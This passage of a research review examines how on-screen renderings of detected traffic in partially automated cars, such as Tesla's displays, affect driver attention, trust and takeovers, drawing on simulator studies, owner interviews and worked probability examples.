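He and colleagues came closest to answering that question. In a simulator, 48 drivers supervised a car that controlled its speed and kept its lane. They could earn money by also doing a word-search task on a touchscreen to their right. Traffic conflicts developed gradually. On a rural road, for example, a line of cars ahead braked one after another behind a slow tractor. In half the conflicts, the automation couldn't brake hard enough and the driver had to step in.

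One group saw only whether the functions were on. Another saw a takeover warning and bars on the windshield showing how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the automation could no longer cope. The third group saw both of these and a small picture of the surrounding traffic in the lower right corner of the windshield.

With the traffic picture, drivers were more likely to act, or move a hand or foot in preparation, before the conflict became obvious. The odds were 2.6 times as high as with the basic display and 9.8 times as high as with the bars and warning alone. Once the early signs of a conflict were visible, drivers with the picture spent the least time on the word search. When they had to step in, they also kept the longest gap to the vehicle ahead.

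Drivers who had only the bars and warning took longer to look at the early signs of trouble, watched them less and never intervened before the conflict was obvious. But when they had to step in, they kept a longer gap than drivers with the basic display, because the warning worked. They also found the automation more satisfying than either of the other groups did, so a carmaker that asks drivers which display they like could choose the one that makes them least attentive.

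This is good evidence that a picture of traffic can support supervision, but the picture was very different from a production rendering. It showed only the vehicles involved in the conflict, marked the conflict, and contained no errors. A Tesla's screen shows a dozen cars, and the driver has to work out which one matters. He et al. also did not report how long people looked at the traffic picture, so we can't tell from the experiment how much time looking at the road they gave up for the benefit.

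Kim, He and colleagues found that adding maneuver messages to a center tablet didn't make drivers look at it for longer.

### Cluster, center screen or windshield

The SEEV model, a widely used account of attention, predicts where people look from four things: how noticeable something is (salience), how often they expect new information there (expectation), how hard it is to look there (effort) and how useful the information is (value). These factors explain why a display's position should matter. *The Impact of Secondary In-Vehicle Display Animations and Their Location* applies the model to decorative animations on car displays.

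Reality View scores high on salience and expectation because it moves constantly, which fits the criticism that it draws drivers' eyes from the road. The animation paper also cites a study in which moving roadside advertisements attracted more attention than static ones but did not significantly increase driving mistakes.

Checking a rendering behind the steering wheel takes less effort than checking one on the center screen. The eyes move a shorter distance, so each check takes less time. But the model also implies that drivers will look at it more often, so moving the rendering closer to the road could increase the total time they spend on it. A windshield display puts the rendering closer still. Vasta and Biondi list a simulator study by Xu and others in which 26 drivers looked more at a head-up display, and less at the road, with partial automation than in manual driving.

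None of these studies moved the same rendering between the instrument panel and the center screen while keeping everything else constant. Comparing a Model S with a Model 3 would not isolate the effect of the rendering's position, because the Model 3 also shows the speed on its center screen, so drivers have to look there anyway. A simulator study could easily test this by showing the rendering behind the wheel to one group and in the center to another, with the speed in the same place for both.

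### Supervising the car or neglecting the road?

Glancing at the display can be part of supervising the automation. For example, a driver who sees a cyclist ahead might look down to check that the car has detected them, then look up again. As Birrell and Fowkes argue about in-vehicle information systems generally, time spent looking at a display may not be a problem in itself.

Drivers can lose time responding to an emergency if they are looking at the display when it begins, as some of the supervising drivers were in the simulator study by Yang, Inoue and colleagues. This can happen even when they have a good reason to look. For example, a pedestrian may step off the opposite curb while the driver is looking for a cyclist on the screen.

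*A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, by Morando, Victor and Dozza, treats repeated looks back and forth between the road and something else as characteristic of an inattentive driver. A driver comparing the screen with the road must look back and forth in the same way, so ordinary glance measures can't distinguish the two.

The timing of glances is better evidence of whether drivers use the rendering to supervise. If they do, they should look at it more when a cyclist comes into view or the car slows for no visible reason, and less on an empty highway. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partial automation, had a suitable design for testing this because it counted glances at the instrument panel and at the road separately, in set periods around events such as fog and erased lane markings.

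Researchers could also check whether a glance at the rendering comes before a correct intervention, but they would have to allow for coincidence. Suppose a driver looks at the screen at random, on average once every 10 seconds. The chance of at least one glance starting in the 5 seconds before any given moment is

1 − *e*^(−5/10) = 39%.

Even if the screen had no influence at all, a glance would therefore precede about four in ten interventions.

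A stronger test would change what the driver sees during the glance. In a simulator, the same cyclist could appear on the road in every trial, but the cyclist's icon would be missing from the screen in half of them, and the car would fail to slow whenever it was missing. The researchers would count only actions that drivers took before they could feel whether the car was slowing. If drivers who had looked at the screen intervened in 60% of the trials with a missing icon and 10% of the others, they would have learned something useful from the glance. If they intervened in 30% of both, the glance would not have helped them decide when to intervene.

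The experiment should also include hazards unrelated to the display, such as the pedestrian on the opposite curb. A rendering could help drivers catch the car's mistakes with cyclists but make them slower to notice other hazards.

### What driver-monitoring cameras count as inattention

Many cars with partial automation have a camera that estimates where the driver's eyes or head are pointing and triggers a warning when they have been away from the road for too long. The camera can't detect why the driver is looking away, so it can't distinguish between a driver checking the icon for a cyclist and one reading a song title if both are on the center screen.

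Drivers can keep each glance away from the road under a time limit and still pay little attention to driving. If a camera system gives a warning after five seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looks at the screen for four seconds and at the road for half a second would never receive one, despite watching the road only 11% of the time. Pnina Gershon of MIT calls such brief looks at the road "check behaviors", according to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics. They can satisfy a monitoring system without fully returning the driver's attention to the road.

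IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many people using Tesla's Autopilot soon learned when its attention reminders would come. Some kept doing other things and made a quick move whenever they needed to stop an alert.

A limit on total time looking away from the road would be harder to evade. If the camera also triggered a warning when drivers looked away for more than 10 seconds in any 30, the driver in the example would get one after 11 seconds. But so would someone who spent slightly more than one second in every three checking the rendering, even if those checks helped them catch the car's mistakes.

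## What do owners conclude from what they see on the screen?

Eye tracking can show that a driver looked at the screen, but researchers have to ask drivers what they concluded from it. Several researchers have asked Tesla owners about their experiences with the car, but rarely about what the screen shows. Owners have mostly commented on it while explaining why they trust the car or why they switched the automation off.

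### What the studies asked

Endsley (2017), whose model of situation awareness underlies much of this research, kept a diary of driving a Tesla Model S. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites Endsley's work as evidence that partial automation can increase situation awareness, but also as evidence of mode confusion and difficulty with unexpected failures. An expert's diary can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss, but it covers only one driver.

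In spring 2016, Dikmen and Burns surveyed 162 Tesla owners found through online forums and social media. Dikmen (2017), in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that 121 completed the survey. On average, owners rated the usefulness of the Autopilot display 4.04 out of 5, where 4 meant "very useful". Owners who found the display more useful tended to trust Autopilot more, with a correlation of 0.40.

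That correlation means the two ratings share about 16% of their variation, but it doesn't show that the display created the trust. People who already trust a car may like everything about it, and the owners who found the display useful were also more satisfied with the car in general. They did not rate their own knowledge of how Autopilot makes decisions significantly higher, so there is little evidence that the display taught them how the system works.

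About 62% of the Autopilot users had seen the car do something unexpected. The survey asked them about the road, what the car did, why they thought it did so and how they responded, but not what the display had shown. That information would have been useful because about three-quarters of the 91 incidents involved trouble with lanes, and lane lines were among the few things the display drew at the time. Some owners may have seen the lines vanish before the car swerved. Dikmen writes that more research is needed on how drivers use the display.

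Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta by video call between February and June 2022. The interviews averaged 78 minutes. They recruited participants through social media, Tesla forums and referrals from other participants. About 82% had access to both systems. Tesla chose who could use FSD Beta, including presidents of owners' clubs and drivers with high safety scores, and warned them by email that the software might "do the wrong thing at the worst time".

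None of the 35 questions in the main part of the interview was about the display. One question was about how often people did various things while the automation was on, from monitoring the road to sleeping, but the list did not include watching the display. The interviews can therefore show some conclusions owners draw from the display, but not how common those conclusions are.

*I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) used a program to search interview transcripts for groups of related words and count how often interviewees connected transparency with trust or safety. It found 9 mentions of transparency with trust and 18 with feeling safe or unsafe. The search terms for transparency included "visibility" but not "screen" or "display", so the count could include an owner talking about poor visibility in snow and miss one talking about what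 the screen showed.

### "It's on the screen, so the car will react"

One owner told interviewers that seeing what the car perceived on the screen made them feel safer, because they were "knowing exactly what it is seeing compared to blindly believing". Another trusted version 10 of FSD Beta more than version 9 "just because it shows so much more on the screen". Their confidence seems to depend on some assumption that the car will respond to whatever it displays, though neither said so outright.

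The assumption was partly justified in 2022, when FSD Beta still planned with detected objects. But a pedestrian's icon didn't mean that the car would wait. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) quotes an owner who was waiting to turn right while a woman stood at the crosswalk. When the light changed, the car turned toward her. The owner didn't mention whether she was on the screen. Either she was, and the car planned badly despite detecting her, or her absence was a warning that the car might not have detected her.

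Both owners who praised the screen also judged the car by how it drove. Going by the participant numbers in the papers, the first owner brakes by hand whenever the car is slow to stop for a stop sign. The second tries each update on the same stretches of road and stops using the update if it repeatedly does something really bad. Their praise may therefore overstate how much they rely on the screen.

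### "It's missing, so the car can't see it"

In another interview, an owner played a video of a drive on which they had taken over to avoid an object in the road. They pointed out that the car's screen did not show the object and said that the car would have hit it. They may be right, but the missing icon was weak evidence. The interviews took place before Tesla added the debris icon, so the software could have detected the object even though it had no suitable icon to display.

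How much an owner can infer from a missing icon therefore depends on the object. The table uses invented numbers to compare a cyclist with a piece of fallen cargo that has no icon of its own.

| | Cyclist | Fallen cargo |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't detect it | 2% | 30% |
| The software detects it, but the screen doesn't show it | 1% | 56% |
| The screen shows it | 97% | 14% |
| Chance that the software hasn't detected it, if it is missing from the screen | 67% | 35% |

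A missing icon raises the chance that the software has failed to detect the cyclist from 2% to 67%. It raises the chance for the cargo only from 30% to 35%, so the driver learns almost nothing from it. But a 35% chance that the car is about to hit something is still a good reason to brake, so an owner who misreads the display can still be right to take over.

The screen did not alert this owner to the danger either. Their fiancé saw the object first and said so. The owner later pointed to the missing icon in a video to explain the takeover. They used another video to explain why they had taken over near a restaurant, where the screen showed the car turning "into nothing" because it had not drawn the road layout correctly.

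### "It vanished, so I took over"

The clearest example of an unstable display comes from a rural railroad crossing with no gates or lights. The owner had stopped manually for a passing train and then switched on FSD Beta. The screen showed the train as a line of semi-trucks. Then the trucks disappeared from the screen, the car began to accelerate toward the train, and the owner braked.

Drawing a train as trucks was a fairly harmless error, since a car should wait for either. It was more serious that the trucks then disappeared from the screen. The car's acceleration is consistent with the display accurately showing what the software detected, because if the software had stopped detecting anything on the crossing, there would have been no reason for the car to wait. The owner said they braked as soon as the car accelerated, so we can't tell whether the trucks' disappearance had already made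 them wary.

One striking case isn't enough to show that flicker is a good reason to take over. An owner is likely to remember the time the trucks vanished and the car moved off better than the times icons vanished and nothing happened. With the jittery display of 2018, a driver who took over at every flicker would hardly have used the automation. This owner was also stopped while watching the screen, and at 45 mph would have had to look away from the train to notice the change.

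### Guessing what the car saw from what it did

Some owners instead inferred what the car had detected from how it drove. One was talking to a passenger with Autopilot on when the car ran over a block of Styrofoam, and concluded that the car hadn't detected it. Another had to brake when the car seemed about to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic, and wondered how it could detect everything else but not those cars.

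A car's failure to react to a hazard is weak evidence that it didn't detect the hazard, as the Tempe crash showed. If a car turns left in front of oncoming traffic, icons for the oncoming cars on the display would point to a planning error. An owner who blames the cameras instead may expect trouble only in glare or darkness, but a planning error could recur at any left turn.

Sudden maneuvers led some owners to suspect that the car had detected something they had missed. Nordhoff and De Winter quote an owner whose car swerved so hard that it bent their wrist. The owner saved the dashcam video to check for a person or an animal and found neither. Another said that needless wiggles in the lane made them anxious because they wondered whether a cat had run out. A ghost object on the screen could have explained either movement, but only to a driver who was looking at the screen at the time.

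The screen can also show drivers that the mistake was theirs. One owner was daydreaming on a highway when the car signaled and moved toward an off-ramp. Thinking the automation had gone wrong, the owner switched it off, then saw on the map that this was their exit.

### Does trust depend on the screen or the driving?

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) used 99 of the interviews to study how trust relates to the car's behavior. They started from the idea of meaningful human control, which holds that people should remain morally responsible for what an automated system does. One condition for such control is that the system responds to people's reasons, which is called "tracking". In this study, a car tracked a driver's reasons if it accelerated, braked, kept its lane or changed lanes as the driver wanted or expected.

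A program searched for passages in which a word such as "brake" appeared shortly before a word about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the car had met the driver's expectations and whether the driver's view was positive. The totals below combine their counts for the four driving tasks.

| What the driver expressed | Car met expectations | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
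| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

When the car met expectations, 63 of 64 comments were positive, compared with 15 of 61 when it didn't. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers often had to use the driver's complaint itself to judge whether the car had met expectations. The program also searched for "comfort" as a sign of both safety and trust, so the totals may include some passages twice.

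The exceptions were owners who forgave the car for doing something unexpected, either because they felt safe knowing they could easily take over or because they assumed the car knew better. One owner described Autopilot announcing a move to a faster lane that didn't look faster, then turning out to be right about ten seconds later. This had happened so often that the owner no longer thought it was a coincidence. Repeated correct announcements like this also make it easier for an owner to believe a wrong one.

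Suryana and colleagues did not code what the display showed, so their analysis can't separate the display's effect on trust from the effect of the driving. Comparing the two Tesla systems suggests that the driving mattered more. In the interviews, 93% of participants said they trusted Autopilot, but only 42% said they trusted FSD Beta, even though its display was generally more detailed. FSD Beta also drove on city streets, which is harder, and made more mistakes there. If the more detailed display raised trust, the effect was too small to make up for that.

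Greater trust in Autopilot also gave drivers less chance to learn from the display, because someone who isn't watching the road can't notice that a cyclist is missing from the screen. Nordhoff and colleagues report that 46 people described becoming complacent and taking their eyes off the road with Autopilot on. One claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up.

### Early adopters and replaced software

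The owners in these studies are unusual. In the 2016 survey, 94% were men, and 94% considered themselves above-average or expert computer users. In the interviews, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. People who spend time on Tesla forums have probably seen other owners discuss what the icons mean, and some film their drives and study them afterward. A typical buyer may draw simpler conclusions from the same picture or ignore it. Some of the interviewees found the picture distracting.

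The owners' accounts also depend on memory, and nobody checked them against the car's data. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some takeovers may have been unnecessary. An owner who brakes because an object is missing from the screen never finds out whether the car would have stopped, so the takeover can strengthen a false belief about what the car can't detect.

Later studies cover other drivers but provide less information about the on-screen picture. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving while using the automation. Salehi et al. (2025) found that people's early understanding of Tesla's Autopilot was mostly accurate, but raised concerns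 about their grasp of its limits in city driving.

The software has changed even more than the owners have. The survey was conducted before Tesla added most of the icons, and the interviews took place before version 12. In 2022, an owner who saw the trucks on the screen vanish at the railroad crossing had good reason to think the car had lost track of the train. That conclusion would be much less reliable when an end-to-end network is driving.

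## Do visible detection errors help drivers notice the car's limits?

At the railroad crossing, the train disappeared from the owner's screen shortly before the car moved toward it. If drivers can learn to recognize such signs, carmakers have a reason to leave detection errors on the screen instead of filtering them out.

### The case for showing raw output

*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) proposes coloring every pixel that a neural network assigns to a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or signpost. The color disappears if the network stops detecting a cyclist, and keeps changing if the network switches between types for the same object. Viewers can therefore see the uncertainty on the object itself, without a separate gauge.

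Earlier designs used gauges or symbols. Beller and others, for example, displayed a simple humanlike symbol when the automation reached its limits, and drivers then took over with more time left before a collision. Colley and colleagues object that such a symbol doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. The driver can't tell whether the car is unsure about a cyclist ahead or a sign across the street.

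Their alternative also has a gap, because flicker can show that a network is unstable but doesn't reveal consistent errors. A network that misses a cyclist in every frame leaves the cyclist uncolored throughout, and one that mistakes a statue for a person may do so without flickering.

Even an unstable detection helps a supervising driver only if the error appears on the screen, the driver compares the screen with the road, the driver draws the right conclusion about the car, and there is time to act on it. If each of these four steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, the driver would benefit from only 24% of errors. In production cars, smoothing often keeps the error off the screen. Researchers have mostly studied the second and third steps, usually with passengers.

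### Comparing the screen with the road

The simulation in Colley and colleagues' first study colored every object correctly, so the study can't show how people respond to errors, but it does show how much harder it is to compare the display with the road on a center screen. Thirty-two people watched five 50-second videos of the same city drive as passengers, with nothing to supervise. One video had no display. In the others, the coloring appeared either on a center tablet or on the windshield, directly over the objects, and covered either road users alone or road users and signposts.

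The table shows the average ratings for no display and for the two versions that included signposts. Participants rated their own awareness on a scale from −14 to 46.

| | No display | Center tablet | Windshield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 16.3 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
| Trust | 4.29 | 4.65 | 5.17 |

The windshield version scored significantly higher than the tablet on both awareness and trust. It also scored significantly higher than no display on awareness, but its advantage in trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Mental effort was higher with the tablet. Adding signposts lowered the tablet's usability score from 64 to 63 out of 100 but raised the windshield's from 74 to 78. The researchers attribute this difference to the need to match each extra object on the tablet to the street. Drivers of production cars usually have to do this matching too, because their cars show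 renderings on dashboard screens.

Matching the screen to the street is especially hard when the screen omits an object. Suppose a driver passes 12 people on a busy street, and the screen shows 11 of them plus a false object in the empty lane ahead. The driver can catch the false object with one glance at the lane. To find the missing person, the driver has to check the screen for each person on the street in turn. At half a second per person, checking all 12 takes 6 seconds, during which a car going 30 mph travels 264 feet.

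When the coloring lies over the street itself, viewers notice some of the people the software misses. In the three-day study by Jansen and colleagues, one participant complained that the software had missed a handful of people at a bus stop and had identified a man on a moped only near the end. An uncolored person stands out among red ones, whereas a center screen with the same error would have shown an ordinary-looking empty sidewalk.

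People don't always react even to errors that are hard to overlook. Omeiza and colleagues had their simulated car give spoken explanations, some of which contained errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. On one ride, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong, and on another, 12 of 24 were. The 39 passengers could press a button whenever an explanation or a decision by the car made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 1.6 times on the ride with one error and 4.9 times on the ride with 12, so 11 more errors led to only about three more presses. Passengers may have noticed other errors that didn't bother them.

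### What viewers concluded from real errors

For their second study, Colley and colleagues filmed a drive through the center of Ulm from the front passenger seat and ran a real neural network on the video. Forty-one people, who too were in the role of passengers, watched the drive once without the network's coloring over the street and once with it. The coloring contained mistakes and flickered, and the researchers deliberately left the flicker in.

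| | Plain video | With coloring |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| Mental effort | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 |

Only the difference in awareness was significant. One participant wrote that the coloring made them realize "how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the system more without the coloring, which fits the argument for showing raw output. Another asked for as little flicker as possible.

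As a group, however, people rated the car's ability to recognize things significantly higher when they could see the coloring, errors included, than when they saw the plain video. Apparently most viewers were more impressed by how much the network got right than worried by what it got wrong. That could be a fair judgment of a network that found most of the people on the street. Without an error rate for that drive, we can't tell whether the ratings became more accurate or too high. The equal trust scores are also hard to interpret, since some people may have gained trust while others lost it.

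An explanation may change what people learn from such a picture. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 114 people to imagine being remote assistants, who help driverless cars that have stopped because they can't handle a situation. Participants watched seven such stops through the car's front camera. Some saw vehicles and pedestrians with boxes around them, some saw them colored in, some saw both markings, and some saw neither.

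The graphics didn't improve understanding or lower trust, although the researchers had expected them to do both by making the system's limits visible. Understanding and trust each averaged between 3.1 and 3.2 out of 5 in all four groups. Self-rated situation awareness didn't differ significantly between the groups in any of the seven scenes.

The trust result is unsurprising because the graphics contained no errors and so revealed no limits of detection. The lack of any gain in understanding casts more doubt on the idea that people can read a detector's output without help. Brandt and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to interpret the graphics, since the instructions didn't cover the technical details. The graphics also didn't suit some of the scenes. For example, correctly marked pedestrians don't explain why the car has stopped when a construction site blocks the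 road.

### Calibration or habituation?

Drivers see the same display every day, so their first reaction to an error may matter less than later ones. In the study by Jansen and colleagues, 50 passengers watched an eight-minute morning commute and an evening return trip on each of three days. The overlays came from real networks and included the networks' mistakes.

| Average rating | Day 1 | Day 3 |
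|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.94 | 1.60 |

All three increases were significant, and the gain in trust was about half a standard deviation. Mental workload and self-rated awareness did not change.

Meanwhile, ten of the 25 participants who wrote comments described incorrect graphics that undermined their trust. The software marked a statue as a person and lights at night as traffic signs. The signs above pedestrians' heads changed so rapidly that one participant reported headaches. After the last evening drive, one person wrote that they were feeling safer, while another wrote that the car had missed many of the lights, people and bikes.

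The researchers suggest that the recurring errors helped to calibrate trust by tempering people's growing acceptance of the car. That would require trust to have moved closer to the car's actual reliability. The ratings would look much the same if people had become used to the errors and stopped minding them, even though an error on the third day was as informative as one on the first.

Some of the results look more like habituation. Participants rated the car's pedestrian detection higher after the first morning, although the same network was still making the mistakes. Ratings for vehicle detection were slightly higher in the evening (5.8 out of 7) than in the morning (5.7), though some participants commented that detection was worse after dark.

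Participants also had a sensible reason to become more trusting. The networks analyzed the videos after the drives, so their errors never affected the driving, and participants watched six trips without an accident. They could conclude that flickering pedestrian detections don't lead to bad driving. That was true of the videos, but believing it would be dangerous in a car that brakes only for what it detects.

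The design can't separate these explanations. Everyone saw the six videos in the same order, so the footage on the third day may have been easier for the networks. The study also had no group without the overlay, so trust might have risen just as much without it. Repeated exposure doesn't always raise trust, since Large and others found that trust stayed stable over five consecutive days in a driving simulator. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* included a group that saw no display for three days, but it compared display designs, not error rates.

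Researchers would get a clearer answer if they doubled the number of missed pedestrians on the third day for half of the participants. Well-calibrated people in that half should then trust the detector less than the other half do, while people who had merely become used to the errors might not notice the change.

### Doubting a car that drives well

Wrong explanations can make people doubt a car even when they watch it drive perfectly. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested this online with 232 people, mostly young adults. They watched short simulator videos as passengers, and heard and read an explanation whenever the car acted. Everyone saw nine scenes, each in three versions with identical driving.

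In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the correct explanation described this. A second version gave the wrong reason for braking, that a cyclist was crossing. A third also gave the wrong action, with the car announcing that it was merging right.

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
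| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People's confidence in the driving fell by nearly half from the first version to the third, though the car did the same thing in each. Confidence was about another half a point lower when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out.

This is good evidence that people judge how a car drives partly by errors in what it communicates. Whether they should depends on where the error comes from. Doubt about the driving is justified if the planner also misclassified the pedestrian as a cyclist. But if separate software wrote the explanation and the planner had the correct classification, the error reflects only on the explanation. The same is true of a wrong icon that comes from an output the driving network doesn't use.

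The errors were also unusually easy to catch. Each explanation came just as the car acted, and viewers could check a single claim against the scene in front of them. They also saw a correct version of every scene at some point. When checking is harder, people may believe what they are told. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and others in which people without expertise tended not to catch wrong explanations and trusted the system anyway. A cyclist missing from a crowded screen may likewise be harder to catch than a voice that says "merging right" while the car brakes.

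The spoken errors in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect on passengers' feelings. The explanations in a third ride were deliberately vague, using "road user" for every pedestrian and "vehicle" for every car, bicycle or motorbike. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Vague explanations | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
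| Anxiety | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Wanting to take over | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Passengers felt as safe with the vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. One passenger said that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because the explanations were correct. A designer can therefore use broader categories to hide errors without displaying anything false, for example by drawing every two-wheeled vehicle on a screen with the same icon.

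Frequent errors made passengers more anxious, but their wish to take over was not significantly stronger with 50% errors than with 5%. One passenger said they had wanted to look at the buildings but felt unable to, because they wanted to be sure that the car was making the right decisions. Designers would want that response from a supervising driver. On these rides, though, the errors never affected the driving.

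### When an empty lane can't be checked

People can also lose trust in a display that is entirely correct. In Woide and colleagues' experiment on overtaking in fog, two groups had the same bird's-eye view of the traffic, but only one group had oncoming cars to check it against. The other group's display correctly showed an empty oncoming lane, and that group trusted the system less.

An empty lane on the display looks the same whether the road is clear or the detector has failed. The researchers think the people who saw only an empty lane concluded that the system couldn't detect oncoming traffic. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because both groups looked at the display for several seconds before the car pulled out. However, only eight people had usable eye-tracking data.

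Both groups could also see that the display correctly showed the slower vehicle ahead. This evidently did not reassure the second group about the oncoming lane, which they had not been able to check. A driver who has seen the display show hundreds of cars correctly should be similarly cautious about whether it will show a cyclist correctly.

The display in this experiment never showed a vehicle that wasn't there, so the experiment did not test how people respond to such errors. Jansen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as evidence that showing nonexistent vehicles undermines trust.

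### What a flicker tells a driver

An example with invented numbers can help show how much a flickering icon should worry a driver. In it, the car's perception is degraded 5% of the time, or 180 seconds per hour of driving. On a raw display, something flickers in 40% of degraded seconds and 4% of good ones. On a smoothed display, those rates are 5% and 0.2%.

The chance that perception is degraded when the driver sees a flicker is the share of all flickering seconds that are degraded:

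Raw: (0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 34%

Smoothed: (0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002) = 57%

| In one hour of driving | Raw display | Smoothed display |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds with a flicker | 72 | 9 |
| Good seconds with a flicker | 137 | 7 |
| Chance that a flicker means degraded perception | 34% | 57% |
| Degraded seconds that look normal | 108 (60%) | 171 (95%) |
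| Chance that perception is degraded when nothing flickers | 3.2% | 4.8% |

A flicker on the smoothed display is stronger evidence of degraded perception than one on the raw display, but flickers are so rare that 95% of degraded seconds look normal. A driver who sees a steady picture therefore learns almost nothing, because the chance of degraded perception only falls from 5% to 4.8%. The raw display reveals many more of the degraded seconds, but it gives about two false alarms for every real one, so drivers may learn to ignore it. The lane-status symbols in the road audit were about as unreliable as the raw display.

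The driver also has to be looking at the screen to notice flicker. A driver who looks at it 10% of the time, at random moments, would see about 21 flickering seconds an hour on the raw display, 7 of them degraded. On the smoothed display, the driver would see fewer than two an hour, about one of them degraded.

A driver can interpret the raw display better by considering the conditions. If perception is degraded 30% of the time in rain at dusk, and flicker is otherwise just as informative, a single flicker means an 81% chance of degradation. If perception is degraded only 1% of the time on a clear afternoon, the same flicker means a 9% chance. With the original 5%, two flickering seconds in a row would raise the chance to 84% if they were independent evidence. They often won't be, because a drawing fault that makes an icon jump once may well make it jump again.

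This favors a design that neither study of raw output tested. The software could keep the icons steady, count the misses that smoothing hides, and fade an object or show a warning when the count stays high. Drivers would not have to tally flickers themselves, but they would be relying on a gauge again. Neither a gauge nor a flicker would help with a cyclist the detector never found.

### Is there time to act?

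Noticing an error on the screen can delay braking. Suppose a driver going 30 mph sees a cyclist ahead and needs half a second to decide to brake and 0.75 seconds to reach the pedal. The car travels 55 feet before it begins to slow, then about 37 feet while braking hard. If the driver first takes 1.5 seconds to look down, search for the cyclist on the screen and look up again, the car travels another 66 feet, which raises the total stopping distance from about 92 feet to 158.

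When the cyclist is close, the driver should respond to the street and ignore the screen. Checking the screen is useful only when the cyclist is far enough away to leave time for it, or when it changes what the driver does next time. A driver who has often seen cyclists missing from the screen at dusk could cover the brake whenever one appears, without looking at the screen. Such learning can help even when there is no time to check, but only if the driver remembers the right lesson and still acts on it weeks later.

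The two simulator experiments with supervising drivers had different results on whether visible detection errors help drivers respond. In the study by Yang, Inoue and colleagues, people learned from the boxes that the detector missed motorcycles, but they didn't react faster. The boxes in the study by Wang and colleagues did seem to improve takeovers. They were shown on a simulated windshield, where a hazard without a box is much easier to spot than on a center screen.

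In both experiments, the errors that revealed the detector's limits were steady. The motorcycles never had a box, and in the study by Wang and colleagues, the hazard had no box when the detector failed. Neither experiment compared raw detections with smoothed ones, so it remains unknown whether a flickering box would make a supervising driver brake sooner.

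## Do polished renderings lead people to trust the car too much?

When a carmaker filters out flicker, the picture looks better, but the driver loses a possible warning. Critics also worry that a better picture will make drivers think the car is more capable. Testing this requires two cars that detect the same things and drive identically but draw the scene differently. If the critics are right, drivers will trust the car with the better-looking picture more, or supervise it less. A rise in trust alone would not show overtrust, but it would be stronger evidence if drivers looked away from the road for longer or braked later when the car failed.

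### Visual quality, steadiness and completeness

A "polished" picture can be more attractive, steadier or more complete, and each of these could mislead a driver in its own way.

| Property | Example | What a driver might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | A plain car icon gains windows and a glass roof | The software perceives the real car in that much detail |
| Steadiness | Parked cars stop shaking on the screen | The software has become surer of where they are |
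| Completeness | Trees and buildings appear beside the road | The software has found everything on the road too |

Unlike the glass roof, a steadier or fuller picture may come from better perception, in which case more trust is reasonable. Tesla's Reality View changed all three properties in one update, so even if owners' trust clearly rose, it would be unclear which change caused it.

### An ugly tablet in an unreliable car

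The closest test of the hypothesis changed the look of an infotainment tablet, not a scene rendering. Frison and colleagues published it in 2019, and *The DAUX Framework* (Frison, 2020) describes it in full. Forty-eight students supervised a simulated partially automated car on a highway. The car drove at 120 km/h and came up behind 12 vehicles going 70 km/h. For half of the students, it slowed down for all 12, but for the other half it failed to detect 3, and the student had to brake.

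Each student took four five-minute drives while using the tablet for tasks such as making a call or changing the radio station. The tablet's design was attractive on two drives and ugly on the other two. With each design, the buttons worked normally on one drive and needed two to eight taps on the other. The tablet controlled the phone, music and climate, and did not show what the car had detected.

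The table shows average trust and distrust on seven-point scales.

| Comparison | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Car detected every vehicle / missed a quarter | 3.91 / 2.55 | 2.34 / 3.56 |
| Tablet easy / hard to use | 3.40 / 3.06 | 2.80 / 3.10 |
| Tablet attractive / ugly | No significant difference | 2.81 / 3.09 |

The ugly design made students more distrustful of the car, but less than a quarter as much as real failures did. One student in the unreliable group trusted the car most with the attractive, easy-to-use tablet and said this was because the car had performed best on that drive. It had performed equally well on all four drives, so this looks like a halo effect.

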